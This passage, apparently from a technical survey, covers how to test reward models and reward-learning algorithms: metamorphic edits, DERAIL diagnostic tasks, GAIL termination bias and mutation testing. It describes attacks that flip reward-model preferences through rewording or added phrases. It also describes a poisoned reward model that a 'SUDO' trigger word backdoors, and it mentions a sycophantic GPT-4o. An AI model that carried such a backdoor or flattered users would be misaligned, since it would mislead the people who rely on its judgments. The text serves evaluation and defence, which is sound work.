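Where there is no obvious order, testers fall back on labels from people or from other models. These labels can be unreliable. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), two Skywork reward models with top results on RewardBench were tested on 2,312 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, from a dataset published by Anthropic. The models' preferences matched the labels only 62% and 64% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be reward model errors and others labelling errors, but the percentages don't separate the two.

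Its second dataset, built on the question set TruthfulQA, uses automatic labels. Two language models answered the questions, and a program scored each answer by its similarity to reference answers. Answers that scored below 0.5 became the losing side of each pair, and TruthfulQA's own best answers became the winning side. The two Skywork models scored the winning answer higher only 28% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The models may score detailed falsehoods highly, or many of the losing answers may be correct but worded differently from the reference. Someone would have to read the pairs to find out.

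A stronger language model could do the labelling, but it may share the faults of the reward model under test. Wu and colleagues mention one well-known example, a bias towards long answers.

### Relations between scores

Metamorphic relations let a tester check a program without knowing any correct output. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. A tester who doesn't know the value of e to the power 0.3 can still run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1. With a reward model, the tester edits a response in a known way and predicts how the score should change.

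| Edit | Expected score | When the expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a sentence | The same | The new wording changes the tone or drops a qualification |
| Rename the variables in a program | The same | The old names helped the reader |
| Change the result of a correct sum | Lower | The question only asked for a rough figure |
| Insert a false statement into a good explanation | Lower | The statement is true in this context |
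| Delete a step from a set of instructions | Lower | The step was unnecessary |

A set of tests needs both edits that should leave the reward unchanged, such as rephrasing, and edits that should lower it, such as deleting relevant content. A reward model that gives every response the same score passes every rephrasing test, and one that scores responses by their length passes every deletion test. Researchers use similar edits to test process reward models, which score each step of reasoning.

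A test that expects two texts to get "the same" reward also needs a tolerance, since a neural network rarely gives different texts exactly equal scores. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a shift of 0.1 turns an even preference into 52.5%, which will seldom matter, though a shift of a whole point might. No fixed tolerance suits every reward model, because some spread their scores more widely than others, so it makes sense to compare the shift with the usual gap between good and bad responses to the same prompt.

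People still derive most relations by hand, and Barr and colleagues call automating their discovery the biggest challenge in the field. For reward models, making the edits may be harder. A tester can negate a number perfectly but can't rephrase 2,000 responses by hand, so another language model usually does it, and the oracle's reliability then depends on how well that model rephrases.

### How real reward models respond to small edits

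Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench pairs and rescored them with ten leading reward models. For example, they put texts in quotation marks, added typos, translated sentences into Spanish and back five times, and added the comment "bad" after every line of correct code. They mainly checked whether the better response still scored higher. Quotation marks make any response slightly worse, so they might justify a lower score, but adding them to both responses shouldn't change which one scores higher.

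The edits lowered accuracy for every type and size of reward model, and some pushed it below 50%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. This is a problem for anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between reward models.

Wu and colleagues treat RewardBench's original ranking of the responses as correct, assuming that it still holds after each edit. One edit deletes a random word from the prompt and from each response. This is usually harmless, but deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" turns it into dangerous advice. Wu and colleagues filtered these edits with an automatic similarity score, which such a sentence might well pass. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly guarantee that some edits preserve meaning, and they relied on small manual checks.

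They also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

Edits lowered the penalised reward model's accuracy on the harder chat questions by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a reward model trained in the standard way. However, its accuracy on the unedited pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and to train a policy on such picks. A judge model preferred the results from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases. This is useful evidence that passing a metamorphic test goes with better output, though the gain is modest. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged the results, so a bias shared by the judge and the penalised reward model may explain part of the gain. *Robust Reward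 Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare other ways of training reward models.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for effects too small to change which response scores higher. They measure confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. If an edit shrinks the gap between two scores from 2 to 0.5, the order holds but confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.62. For each kind of edit, they divide the average fall by its standard deviation. To test whether chance could explain a fall, they randomly flip the sign of each pair's change, repeat this many times, and count how often the result is a fall at least as large. They also correct for running many tests at once.

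Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, using five edits to the prompt, such as typos and stray web links, and five to the responses. On chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models, and substituting synonyms did so in 20. (They themselves count 21 models that fail on chat.) Edits to the prompt did less damage, and results on maths and code were much steadier. They suggest that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning.

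The audit takes the reward model's confidence before an edit as its ground truth and assumes that the edit preserved the meaning. The paper prints one sample of each kind of edit, and in two of the ten the facts change. One original response correctly says that if the first of a month is a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the "lengthened" version says it is a Wednesday. A reward model should lose confidence in that answer, yet the audit would count the drop as a weakness. Lengthening did not significantly lower any of the 26 models' confidence on the maths questions in RM-Bench, but it did for 12 of them on those in RewardBench 2. The audit cannot show whether the extra length misled those 12 models or the lengthened answers were actually worse.

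The other sample is a synonym edit. The original wrongly calls the Danish dish flæskesteg "roast beef", and the edited version correctly calls it pork. If this was the worse response in its pair, the edit removed the reason it was worse, and confidence should fall. Ten samples are too few to show how common this is, but synonym edits are also among those that most of the models failed.

Zang and colleagues checked their audit against trained policies. They used PPO to train two policies on each of ten reward models, five with low risk scores and five with high ones. One policy trained normally, and the other trained on noisy prompts and in a setting that pushed its responses towards unusual styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies on 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often the policy trained on noisy prompts won, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

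That correlation is strong, but choosing five models from each end tends to inflate it, and the noise in training was the same kind as in the audit. Each policy also competed only with the other policy trained with the same reward model, so a reward model that trained two equally bad policies would score well. The result therefore supports using the audit to predict whether this kind of noise will disturb training, but gives little evidence about how good the trained policy will be.

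*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for the edits that do most harm. It keeps only the pairs that a reward model got right according to the labels. It finds the five words or word fragments in each response that most affect the score, asks GPT-4o to reword those without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times or until the preference flips. A second attack adds a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. It tries up to five such pairs of phrases. The results on the harmlessness data were:

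| Reward model | Agrees with labels | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The last model has the best figure in every column, but researchers had deliberately corrupted 10% of its training examples. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reverses 92.5% of its correct preferences. A metamorphic test would catch this, since adding a meaningless word should not change the model's preferences, but only if the tester tried that word.

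The study counts a flip as an error, which is right only if people would still prefer the same response after the edit. That is doubtful for the added phrases. A correct answer with a warning that it may be misleading is worse, since a user who believes the warning will ignore the answer. Adding the same phrase to both responses would be a fairer test. Rewording can also change a response in ways that matter to people. In one printed example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to relax begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". After rewording it begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and some people would mark it down for that. A search that stops at the first flip also tends to select such rewordings, because they are the most likely to change a sensible judge's mind. The flip rates therefore show how often a search can find a flip, and ordinary rewording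 would probably cause fewer.

A tester can reduce the false alarms by asking someone who hasn't seen the scores to rank the two responses in each flipped pair. Rewording flipped 586 pairs for the Llama-based Skywork model, so at a minute each this would take about ten hours. This check would miss cases where an edit reversed the correct order but the reward model kept its original ranking. To find those, the person would also need to rank a random sample of the pairs that didn't flip.

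## Writing small diagnostic environments

A tester who writes the whole task knows its true reward, so the oracle problem goes away. Freire and colleagues used this idea to build DERAIL, a suite of nine diagnostic environments. Each is a very small simulated task that reveals one specific weakness of a learning algorithm. Three have fewer than ten states, so a tester can work out the right behaviour by hand.

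### Three design rules

Freire and colleagues chose their tasks by three rules. Under the first, isolation, each task tests only one thing, such as whether the algorithm copes with noise or is free of a known design flaw. A bad score then shows which part of the algorithm needs work, whereas a bad score on a realistic task could have many causes.

The second rule, parsimony, is that a task should be as simple as its purpose allows. Simple tasks run quickly, so the tester can repeat them enough times to average out luck. They also suit older algorithms that work only when there are few enough states to list. Tests of whether an algorithm can handle very large inputs have to be an exception.

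The suite as a whole should test many different capabilities. But because each task isolates one weakness, even a suite with excellent coverage will miss failures that come from several weaknesses combined, unless someone writes a task for the combination. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, came from several changes that each looked fine separately.

### Four small tasks and the weaknesses they expose

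In RiskyPath, the policy starts two moves from a goal, where it earns 1 point per step. It can take a safe route through a halfway state or a shortcut. Half the time the shortcut leads straight to the goal, and otherwise it leads to a pit, where the policy loses 100 points per step. In a five-move episode, the safe route earns 4 points. The shortcut earns 5 points if it leads to the goal and loses 500 if it leads to the pit, for an average of −247.5.

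RiskyPath targets maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an early method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The method assumes that a demonstrator produces each complete sequence of moves with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Given the true reward, it predicts a successful shortcut e⁵/e⁴, or about 2.7, times as often as the safe route, because it treats the shortcut's chance outcome as if the demonstrator could choose it. An expert always takes the safe route, so the method can only fit the demonstrations by distorting the reward. It did poorly on RiskyPath, and a later version that handles chance correctly did well.

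NoisyObs tests whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant information. The policy starts in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid and earns a point for each step it spends in the centre. It observes its two coordinates and 20 numbers that are random noise. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, copies the expert's action in each state. It was close to perfect here.

The Branching task tests exploration. The policy has to make ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. A random policy succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. In 500,000 steps, the length of a DERAIL training run, it would get about 50,000 attempts and reach the goal about 49 times. With three options at each choice, it would probably reach the goal once or not at all. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations can copy the path, but an algorithm that learns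 from comparisons has to reach the goal before any comparison can favor it.

In InitShift, the expert demonstrations start from a different position than the learner does. The policy makes two left-or-right choices in a small tree with rewards at the ends of the branches. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to earn 2 points. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where going left earns 1 point and going right loses 1. Every demonstration shows the expert going right, so algorithms that learned to reward particular actions went right too and did worse than random. This task was easy for preference learning because it compares things the learner itself has done.

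The other four tasks are larger.

| Task | What the policy has to do | Weakness it exposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | Follow a random curve by choosing how far to move up or down | Trouble with continuous actions | Most algorithms did well, but behavioural cloning was close to random |
| LargestSum | Say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Trouble with large inputs | Behavioural cloning matched the expert, and most others didn't |
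| ProcGoal | Walk to a nearby goal from a random place on a large grid | Failure to generalise to new positions | Most did fairly well, but results varied a lot between runs |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Failure to learn a general procedure | Most did fairly well, and behavioural cloning earned nothing |

ProcGoal has about 808,000 possible starting arrangements, but a training run includes only about 17,000 episodes, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing the arrangements.

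### Termination bias

EarlyTerm is the most useful DERAIL task to study because the fault behind it also occurs in larger tasks. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found the fault in a family of methods that includes generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier alongside the policy. The classifier estimates the probability D that each move came from the expert, and the policy's reward increases with D.

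Programmers commonly turn the discriminator's output D into a reward using either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. For D = 0.5, these give 0.69 and −0.69. Many implementations also assign zero reward after an episode ends. A policy therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it quickly under the second, regardless of what the expert did.

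Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a path that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert walks straight to the goal. Another policy goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The move from start to middle makes up half of each one's moves, so D is 1/2. The last move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other policy's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 for that move. Under −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes are worth:

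expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

The classifier has made no mistake here, and the detour still earns more.

The EarlyTerm environment has three states. The policy can move back and forth between the first two until ten steps have passed, or leave for the third, which ends the episode, after two steps at the earliest. Suppose the learned reward is a constant c on every step and the terminal state counts as zero. Staying then earns 10c, and leaving as early as possible earns 2c. The policy therefore stays if c is 0.5, since it earns 5 rather than 1, and leaves if c is −0.5, since it earns −1 rather than −5. Its behaviour depends only on the sign of c.

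The task comes in two versions. In EarlyTerm+ every step is truly worth 1 point, and in EarlyTerm− every step is worth −1.

| Policy | True return in EarlyTerm+ | True return in EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Stays for all ten steps | 10 | −10 |
| Acts at random | about 3.9 | about −3.9 |
| Leaves after two steps | 2 | −2 |

Code that always produces a positive reward gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ and does worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Code that always produces a negative reward does the opposite. A tester who runs only one version has an even chance of picking the one the faulty code passes. The online list of these environments, seals' *Diagnostic Tasks*, gives the two versions separate names, so it's easy to run one and forget the other.

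A larger task can hide the same fault. Kostrikov and colleagues took an untrained GAIL classifier, which gave D = 0.5 for every move, and trained a policy on the resulting reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scores more the longer it survives. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and it beat behavioural cloning. Anyone who tested only on Hopper would have mistaken some of that score for evidence of learning. On simulated robot-arm tasks where the arm had to finish quickly, GAIL's positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

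Their repair is to let the algorithm learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. In EarlyTerm, if the eight unused steps also earn c, leaving after two steps earns 2c + 8c, the same as staying, so the sign of c no longer matters. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), the repair doesn't handle tasks with several endings, only some of which count as success. For example, a robot might end an episode by putting a cup on a shelf or by dropping it. EarlyTerm can't reveal this problem because it has only one way to end, so a tester who cares about such tasks needs another environment with a good ending and a bad one.

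Even after a perfect repair, the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the reward, which is a problem for evaluation, according to the documentation of imitation, a library of code for learning from demonstrations and preferences. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an algorithm can solve the task by learning only the "single bit" that longer episodes are better. Its success is poor evidence that it could learn a more complicated reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or preference learning on episodes of varying length. Users can override this for a few purposes, including unit tests that check whether the code still runs.

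### What the suite found

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times per task, each time with a different random seed, and rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

The clearest finding was that implementations of the same algorithm behaved differently. Two of three public implementations of GAIL were biased towards long episodes. They matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third was biased towards short episodes and had the opposite results. Two implementations of a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, also differed on Parabola, where one was close to the expert and the other did worse than random. A developer who reads that GAIL works on some task therefore still has to test the particular implementation they plan to use.

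The study used default values for most settings and did no tuning, so poor settings may explain some of the low scores. The EarlyTerm results are harder to explain that way, because a reward with a fixed sign would produce the same pattern of passing one version and failing the other.

Learning from preferences had a different problem, which its reasonable average scores over 15 runs would hide. Some runs matched the expert, while others were little better than random. On EarlyTerm, this happened because the program compared clips of equal length and every step has the same reward, so every comparison was a tie. The reward network learned nothing and kept its random starting values, which sometimes happened to produce the right behaviour.

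On other tasks, Freire and colleagues suspected that the clips were too similar to each other. The program takes its clips from the policy it is training. If the policy first reaches an excellent state halfway through training, the reward network has no data on that state and may give it a low score. The policy then learns to avoid the state, and nobody compares it with anything else. Results on NoisyObs gave some support to this explanation. On a 7 × 7 grid with 24 seeds, the average score was higher with 50 noise numbers than with 5 or 500. A little extra randomness seems to have kept the policy from settling too early, though too much made the reward harder to learn.

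They tried three repairs:

- Training the policy more slowly raised scores on NoisyObs and, modestly, on Branching.
- Taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips raised scores on NoisyObs, Branching and LargestSum, and left the others about the same or better.
- Paying the policy a bonus for reaching situations that had seldom appeared in a comparison also helped on those three tasks, but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the policy spent too much time exploring.

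The suite was clearly useful because it showed that the bonus improved exploration. A single large task might have shown only that the bonus made things worse overall, and the developers might have dropped a good idea when they just needed to make the bonus smaller.

A control run also helps to interpret a low score. Freire and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on the true reward, so any shortfall had to come from the optimiser. The policy came close to the expert's performance in most runs, but not in every run of Sort. A mediocre score on Sort is therefore weaker evidence against a reward-learning algorithm than the same score on a task PPO always solves.

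### From small tasks to large ones

Freire and colleagues write that broad coverage "gives confidence that an algorithm passing all diagnostic tasks will perform well" on general tasks. This is a reason for the suite's design, but they did not test it. They didn't run the same algorithms on realistic tasks and correlate the two sets of scores, and they tried their three repairs only on the small tasks.

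The suite's tasks are now part of seals, a package that also contains versions of standard robot simulations adapted to remove giveaways such as episode endings and a visible score. McKinney and colleagues used the package's HalfCheetah, which adds the robot's position to the reward network's input because the true reward depends on how fast the robot moves forward. *imitation* (2022), a paper on the library of the same name, used five of the adapted simulations as benchmarks. Both studies used the package's large tasks, so their results don't show whether the small ones predict anything.

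*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) is an older suite of the same kind for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the true reward is available during training. Each experiment should be targeted, simple, challenging, fast and scalable. Fast means that it takes under 30 minutes on a standard processor, and scalable means that it comes in a range of sizes, so that it shows where an algorithm stops working.

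Their memory task shows why the range is useful. The policy receives a signal at the first step and has to repeat it at the last, in episodes of 1 to 100 steps. One algorithm with a memory did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, because a setting limited its training to stretches of 30 steps. It would have passed a test with a fixed length of 20 and failed one with a fixed length of 50, but neither result would have pointed to the setting.

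Osband and colleagues recommend the suite as a "unit-test" for large projects. If a team tries to improve its algorithm's exploration and performance on the large task doesn't improve, the change may not work, or exploration may not have been the problem. A small exploration task can distinguish between these explanations in minutes, while another large run might take days and cost thousands of dollars. This is a good argument for using small tests to diagnose failures, but the paper doesn't measure how well they predict them.

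Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct evidence in *MDP Playground*. They built toy tasks with adjustable difficulties, such as delayed rewards or random errors in how the world responds. They then added the same difficulties to Atari games and simulated robots, and checked whether performance in both settings followed the same rank order as the difficulty changed. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 comparisons. It was positive in four of the other five and zero in the last, where they delayed the reward in Breakout. They think the added delay made little difference because Breakout already has long delays.

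This is far better than chance. If each comparison had five levels of difficulty, as their toy delay experiment did, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.7 only about 12% of the time, or about three times in 24. But some agreement is expected, since more noise usually makes any task harder. The correlations show that a given difficulty tends to affect an algorithm in the same direction in toy and large tasks, but not that an algorithm that performs well on the toy version will perform well on the large one.

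More surprisingly, performance on the toy task was best when the policy acted at an intermediate rate. When Rajan and colleagues then tuned this rate on the simulated robots, performance improved by as much as 100% in some cases compared with the standard rate. They learned from the toy task which setting was worth tuning, but they warn that it can't be used to find the right value for a larger task. They also expect toy tasks to be worse at telling apart algorithms that differ only slightly.

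They also found a real bug this way. An algorithm called Rainbow was failing in one version of a popular software library. They switched off its parts one at a time on a toy task and traced the failure to the part that adds randomness to the network. The paper gives two accounts of which failure came first. In one, Rainbow failed on the toy task and then on larger ones. In the other, it failed on Atari first, and the toy task helped explain why. The small test predicted the failure only if the first account is right.

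*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) likewise argues that small environments still yield useful insights and let researchers without much computing power take part. But all of this work uses a true reward. A learned reward adds errors of its own, and McKinney and colleagues' grid experiments did not reveal a problem that was obvious in HalfCheetah.

Rankings of algorithms are especially likely to change in a new setting. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded behaviour, including robot simulations and Atari games. When they drew random groups of 10 to 15 from the 57 sets with continuous control, the best algorithm in the group differed from the winner on the full collection about 20 to 25% of the time. The ranking also depended on who or what had produced the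 recordings. Between sources such as humans, scripted controllers and trained policies, the average rank agreement was about 0.17, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. Ignoring ties, two sources agreed on which of two algorithms was better about 58% of the time.

Omi and colleagues didn't compare small tasks with large ones, but they found that the method that does best on a dozen fairly realistic tasks is often not the best on other realistic tasks. DERAIL's nine toy tasks are unlikely to be a better guide. Its demonstrations all come from an ideal expert, and human demonstrations are one of the sources on which Omi and colleagues found that rankings changed. They also found that the choice of settings caused more variation than the choice of seed in 92% of the cases they examined, so running DERAIL with 15 seeds and default settings leaves out the larger source of variation.

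A task that is difficult for one algorithm seems likely to be difficult for another. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the performance of PPO and that of DQN, another common algorithm, in experiments on environments ranging from fewer than 100 states to millions. This is some reassurance for a tester who wants to use one environment to test several algorithms.

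The evidence supports using small tasks to find gross faults and to see the direction of a change's effect on an algorithm. It gives much less support for using them to choose the best of several working algorithms. None of these studies measured how often a learned reward that passes its small tasks fails in a large one.

### From a fault list to a new environment

The last fault on the starting list is a habit that spreads beyond the setting where the reward applies, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The following steps build an environment that tests for it.

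1. Write the fault as a prediction about behaviour. Here, a policy that learns to use creature words in the playful setting will also use them in the plain one.

2. Build the smallest task in which a correct policy and a faulty one act differently. An episode can be a single choice. The policy sees a 1 for the playful setting or a 0 for the plain one, and picks a reply with or without a creature. The creature earns 1 point in the playful setting and 0 in the plain one, and the reply without it earns the reverse. To imitate the real case, make 95% of the training episodes playful. Simulated judges then compare pairs of replies from the same setting.

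3. Work out the scores by hand. A correct policy earns 1 point per episode, a random one 0.5, and one that always mentions creatures 0.95. If random is 0 and correct is 1, the faulty policy scores 0.9, which looks like a pass. The test therefore has to score the plain setting separately, where the faulty policy earns nothing.

4. Write a second version in which the fault helps. Make the creature the right choice in both settings. A policy that always mentions creatures passes this version and fails the first, and one that never mentions them in the plain setting does the opposite. The algorithm has to pass both, as with EarlyTerm.

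5. Run three controls. A random policy should score close to 0. A policy trained on the true reward should pass, and if it doesn't, the optimiser or the task needs fixing first. A copy of the algorithm with the fault planted on purpose should fail the first version. In this case, the tester can plant the fault by hiding the setting from the reward network.

6. Vary the difficulty. Try playful shares of 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and record where the algorithm starts to fail. NoisyObs is a warning against assuming that the score will fall steadily.

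7. Fix the settings, the number of seeds and the pass threshold before looking at any results. If the large run will get a tuned algorithm, tune the one in the test as well, and give every candidate the same number of attempts.

The threshold should first be set for the score of a single run. Requiring a rescaled score of 0.9 in the plain setting means the policy must choose the right reply at least 95% of the time. The next step is to count how many runs pass, because an average can hide useless runs.

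The number of seeds a test needs depends on how rare a fault the tester wants to catch. If a fault ruins one run in five, the chance that it ruins none of 15 runs is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. For a fault that ruins one run in ten, the chance is 21%, and it takes 29 runs to get it below 5%. But requiring every run to pass also causes false alarms. A sound algorithm that fails 2% of its runs through bad luck would fail a 15-run test 26% of the time.

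Running 30 seeds and allowing two failures is a better rule. The sound algorithm then fails the test about 2% of the time, and an algorithm with a fault that ruins one run in five passes about 4% of the time. Thirty runs take little time on a task this small. Rajan and colleagues' toy runs took about 35 seconds each on one core of a laptop, so 30 would take under 20 minutes. Catching rarer faults requires more runs. A tester shouldn't repeat a failed test until it passes, since even an algorithm that fails half the time will pass eventually.

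For each environment, the tester should also write down what the same fault would look like in the real system. Here, creature words would become more common in plain conversations after a short training run. If the team checks that prediction every time it trains a real policy, it will gradually learn whether passing this environment predicts that the real system won't have the fault.

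## Whether catching planted faults means catching real ones

One way to check a new diagnostic environment is to run it on a copy of the algorithm with a planted fault, which shows whether the test can fail at all. Software engineers have planted faults in ordinary programs since the 1970s, and now plant thousands of them to grade whole test suites, a practice called mutation testing. It is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch accidental ones, and researchers have disagreed about how far that is true.

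### From a planted fault to a score

Suppose developers don't want a few huge scores from a reward model to dominate training. They cap every score at 5 before it reaches the optimiser:

```
if score > 5:
    score = 5
return score
```

A mutation tool makes mutants of this function by applying fixed rules called mutation operators. Typical operators replace one comparison with another, change a constant or delete a statement. The developers have one test, which checks that an input of 7 returns 5. They are considering a second, which checks that an input of 3 returns 3.

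| Version of the function | Result for 7 | Result for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 |
| "Greater than" becomes "less than" | 7 | 5 |
| "Greater than" becomes "not equal to" | 5 | 5 |
| The second line sets the score to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The second line does nothing | 7 | 3 |
| "Greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to" | 5 | 3 |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original, since its only change is to replace a score of exactly 5 with 5. The first test kills three of the other four mutants, for a mutation score of 75%. The survivor turns every score into 5, and the first test misses it because that test has no score below the cap. Adding the second test, which has one, raises the mutation score to 100%.

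Finding the equivalent mutants is harder in longer programs. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) proved that an automatic method for finding tests that kill all the other mutants would also have to decide which mutants are equivalent. No algorithm can do that for programs in general, so people have to judge many cases themselves. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* found that language models identified equivalent mutants in Java programs better than earlier techniques did.

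A perfect mutation score doesn't mean the function is correct. The developers may have meant to limit scores at both ends, so that −50 would become −5, but forgotten the lower limit. Both tests would pass, and together they would catch all four mutants, but a score of −50 would still reach the optimiser unchanged. A mutation tool changes existing code, so none of its mutants can reveal the missing lines.

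### The two assumptions

Mutation testing depends on two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent, so a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones.

Budd and colleagues based an argument on the first assumption. Suppose a program P passes all its tests, and every program close to P either behaves exactly like P or gives a different result on at least one of those tests. Then P is correct, as long as P or one of the programs close to it is correct.

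To see why, suppose P is wrong. Then some other program Q on the list must be right. Q behaves differently from P, so at least one test gives different results for the two. But P passed that test, so Q must fail it, which contradicts Q being right.

A program has far too many possible mutants, or altered versions, to check them all. If it allows 1,000 different small changes, there are 1,000 mutants with one change, 499,500 with two and about 166 million with three. The coupling effect lets testers check only the 1,000 with one change and assume that the same tests would expose the rest.

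Budd and colleagues proved this assumption for decision tables, very simple programs that match combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions, provided that each rule leads to a different set of actions. It can fail when two rules lead to the same set. In their example, eight inputs kill every single-change mutant of a table, but a second table agrees with the first on all eight and treats another input differently. For ordinary programs, only data on real faults can show how often the coupling effect holds.

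### Evidence from 357 real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They made about 230,000 mutants of the repaired code. For each fault, they took the developers' tests and added a test that exposes the fault. If the added test also detected mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

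By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Some of this coupling arose because the added test ran more of the program. Tests that ran lines no other test had run killed new mutants 94% of the time, and 28 on average, compared with 59% of the time, and two on average, for tests that ran only lines already covered.

The other 27% consisted of 95 faults, which Just and colleagues examined by hand.

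| Why no mutant was coupled to the fault | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too weak | 25 | A missing return statement, or two arguments in the wrong order |
| Tools lacked a suitable operator | 7 | A missing call to a function that cleans up text |
| The algorithm was wrong | 37 | The developers had to rewrite or modify the algorithm |
| The program contained code it shouldn't have | 7 | An unnecessary special case |
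| Other faults with no obvious operator | 19 | A number too small for the computer to store, or one wrong entry in a lookup table |

Better tools could therefore cover about a third of the uncoupled faults. No obvious mutation operator would cover the other 63, which make up nearly 18% of all the faults in the study.

The 73% probably overstates the share of faults a developer would have noticed in advance, because the mutants came from the repaired code. In the capping example, the repaired function has two extra lines for the lower limit. Disabling those lines makes a mutant that only the new test kills, so the missing limit would count as a coupled fault, even though the developer who forgot it had no such lines to mutate.

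The figure also depends on how closely a mutant has to match the fault. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter rule to 144 faults from the same collection, requiring a mutant to fail exactly the tests that exposed the real fault, and for the same reasons. About 51% of the faults had such a mutant. A developer doesn't need a match that close, because a mutant that also breaks other things can still lead them to write the right test.

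### The dispute over the number of tests

Just and colleagues also had programs generate 35,141 test suites, and found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more of the real faults. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, but they did not hold the number of tests fixed. A suite with more tests will usually kill more mutants and find more faults, even if its tests are no better chosen.

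Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the effect of suite size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults from C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes from a large pool of tests, then 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes. With varying sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

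Papadakis and colleagues also compared which tests detected each mutant with which tests exposed the real fault. On a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical behaviour), only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, but half of the faults had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more. The low share of similar mutants is partly to be expected, because most mutants are in code that has little to do with a given fault. For ten of the C faults, they repeated the analysis using only mutants in the faulty statements or directly dependent on them, and the correlations stayed weak.

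Despite this, the highest-scoring suites found more faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The difference was statistically significant for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect the fault in Java and 46 points more likely in C.

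Both results can be true if, for example, only one of 100 mutants resembles the real fault. Killing that mutant adds only one point to the mutation score, so the score is weak evidence of whether a suite has killed it, unless the suite kills all 100. A suite that kills 90 may still have missed it.

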